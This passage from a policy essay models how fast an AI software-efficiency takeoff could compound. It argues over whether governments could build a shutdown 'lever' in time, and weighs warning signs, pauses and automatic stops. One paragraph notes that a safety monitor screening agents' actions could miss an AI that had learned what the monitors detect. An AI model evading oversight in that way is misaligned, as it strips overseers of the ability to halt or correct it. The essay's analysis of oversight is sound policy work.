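t = d(1 − kⁿ) ÷ (1 − k)

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by month t:

n = ln(1 − t(1 − k)/d) ÷ ln k

"Capability" here means how efficiently AI software uses computing power, the same quantity that Davidson and Houlden model. With d = 3 and k = 0.7, the calculation gives about 0.3 doublings after one month, 2.6 after six and 6.5 after nine, which makes the software 1.2, 6 and nearly 90 times as efficient as at the start.

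Three months is a plausible length for the first doubling. The efficiency trend that Scher and colleagues cite works out to one doubling about every seven and a half months, and at twice that pace a doubling would take just under four months. The comparison is only rough, because METR measured benchmark scores, which also reflect bigger training runs. It also doesn't show that a takeoff has begun, because progress could speed up once and then stay at its new pace.

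The value of k is more aggressive. If AI does all the research and its output grows in line with its efficiency, then k = 2^(1/r − 1), so a k of 0.7 requires an r of about 2. That is well above Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2, which gives a k of about 0.9.

With k = 0.7, the first doubling takes 3 months, the next takes 2.1, the one after that about 1.5, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than d ÷ (1 − k), which is ten months, so the formula implies infinitely many doublings before that date. That can't happen, because software has physical limits and by month nine the next doubling would take only nine days, less than a normal training run. The ten-month mark is best read as the point by which growth has either hit some limit or far outpaced human institutions.

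The table shows the number of doublings for other values of k, with the first doubling still taking three months.

| k | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | Limit reached | Limit passed | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 30 months |
| 1 (steady growth) | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| 1.2 (slowing growth) | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | None |

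All five cases look nearly the same for the first three months. An official watching the first doubling couldn't tell a takeoff that would run away within six months from one that was already fading. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### When building during a crisis is too late

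The building schedule is 19 weeks, or about 4.4 months. If work started on the first day of the takeoff, the lever would be ready after 1.4 to 1.9 doublings across all rows of the table, when the software would be roughly three or four times as efficient as at the start. That is not obviously too late, but it depends on how dangerous the AI was to begin with, which the formula doesn't measure.

Starting late does far more damage. If officials waited three months to be sure that something was happening, they would finish the lever at about month seven. By then, capabilities would have gone through nearly four doublings with k = 0.7, and the limit would already have passed with k = 0.5. If they waited six months, they would miss the ten-month limit as well. Building the parts one after another would add 13 weeks, the same delay as waiting three months.

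The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took one month instead of three, the limit for k = 0.7 would come after 3.3 months, and governments would be too late even if they started building the lever immediately. If it took six months, the lever would be ready before the first doubling ended.

A lever built in a crisis would come too late if the takeoff lasted a few months and officials were slow to recognize it, or if the plan relied on chip controls or a treaty. The claim that it would come too late is weaker for a takeoff lasting a year or more, and wrong as a general rule.

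It also leaves out what officials could do before the lever is finished. They could ask the leading developers to pause on the first day, under whatever law came closest to authorizing it, and build the rest of the lever during the pause. If getting the pause took a week, the loss in the example would be less than a tenth of a doubling. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 without an order, so a request might well succeed. It would fail if one important developer refused, or if officials couldn't tell whether a company had stopped.

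### Could warnings come early enough?

Officials could avoid starting too late by acting on signs that appear before a takeoff begins. The best sign is probably the share of research that AI leads. At Anthropic, that share rose by 25 percentage points in five months, and at that rate it would reach 100 percent in about November 2027. This linear forecast is crude, but a government could still tie deadlines to the share, for example by requiring a complete list of sites by the time AI leads half of the research at any company.

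Other measures could confirm the trend. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months, whereas it had earlier doubled every seven. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers compared Claude's choice of the next step in a research project with a human's. Claude's choice was at least as good 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

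Officials depend on the companies for nearly all of these numbers. CSET says public evidence on automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. A company that saw its research accelerating sharply would have a commercial reason not to disclose it. Mandatory reporting would partly fix this lack of information, and unlike a shutdown power, it wouldn't require anyone to agree that an emergency was near.

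A warning also does little good if nobody acts on it, as happened at OpenAI before the July break-in. Congress had not passed a shutdown law by early December, despite that incident, Anthropic's figures and METR's report. Todd's comparison suggests waiting for experts to agree would lengthen the delay, since most have recently been slow to believe how fast AI was improving.

If growth were slow, even this record might be good enough. A government that took a full year to build its lever would finish after four doublings if growth held steady at the same starting pace, and it could anticipate each one. If the initial doubling time were closer to the historical seven and a half months, the government would finish after fewer than two.

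### When a ready lever still fails

Even a finished lever would be too slow for Yudkowsky's shortest takeoff scenario. The June withdrawal and OpenAI's first stop in July each took roughly five hours. If an AI could become far more capable in that time, only an automatic stop would help.

Automatic stops have to handle false alarms. According to KSL, Anthropic's screening system made more than a billion decisions about agents' actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. If every block halted all research, research would be halted constantly, and staff would soon find a way around the rule. But a rule that required a more serious pattern could miss an AI that had learned what the monitors detect.

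In a slower takeoff, officials may have the means to stop it but choose not to. The early stages would probably bring benefits, including new medicines and a growing military lead, and the evidence of danger might be as disputed as the evidence about Fable was. A president could also reasonably worry that stopping would hand the lead to China.

After a pause, developers could resume from their checkpoints with more chips than before. In the example, a three-month halt beginning in month six would still leave officials facing the remaining four months of takeoff when it ended. A pause would help only if people used the time to research how to make AI systems safe and to build the slower parts of the lever.
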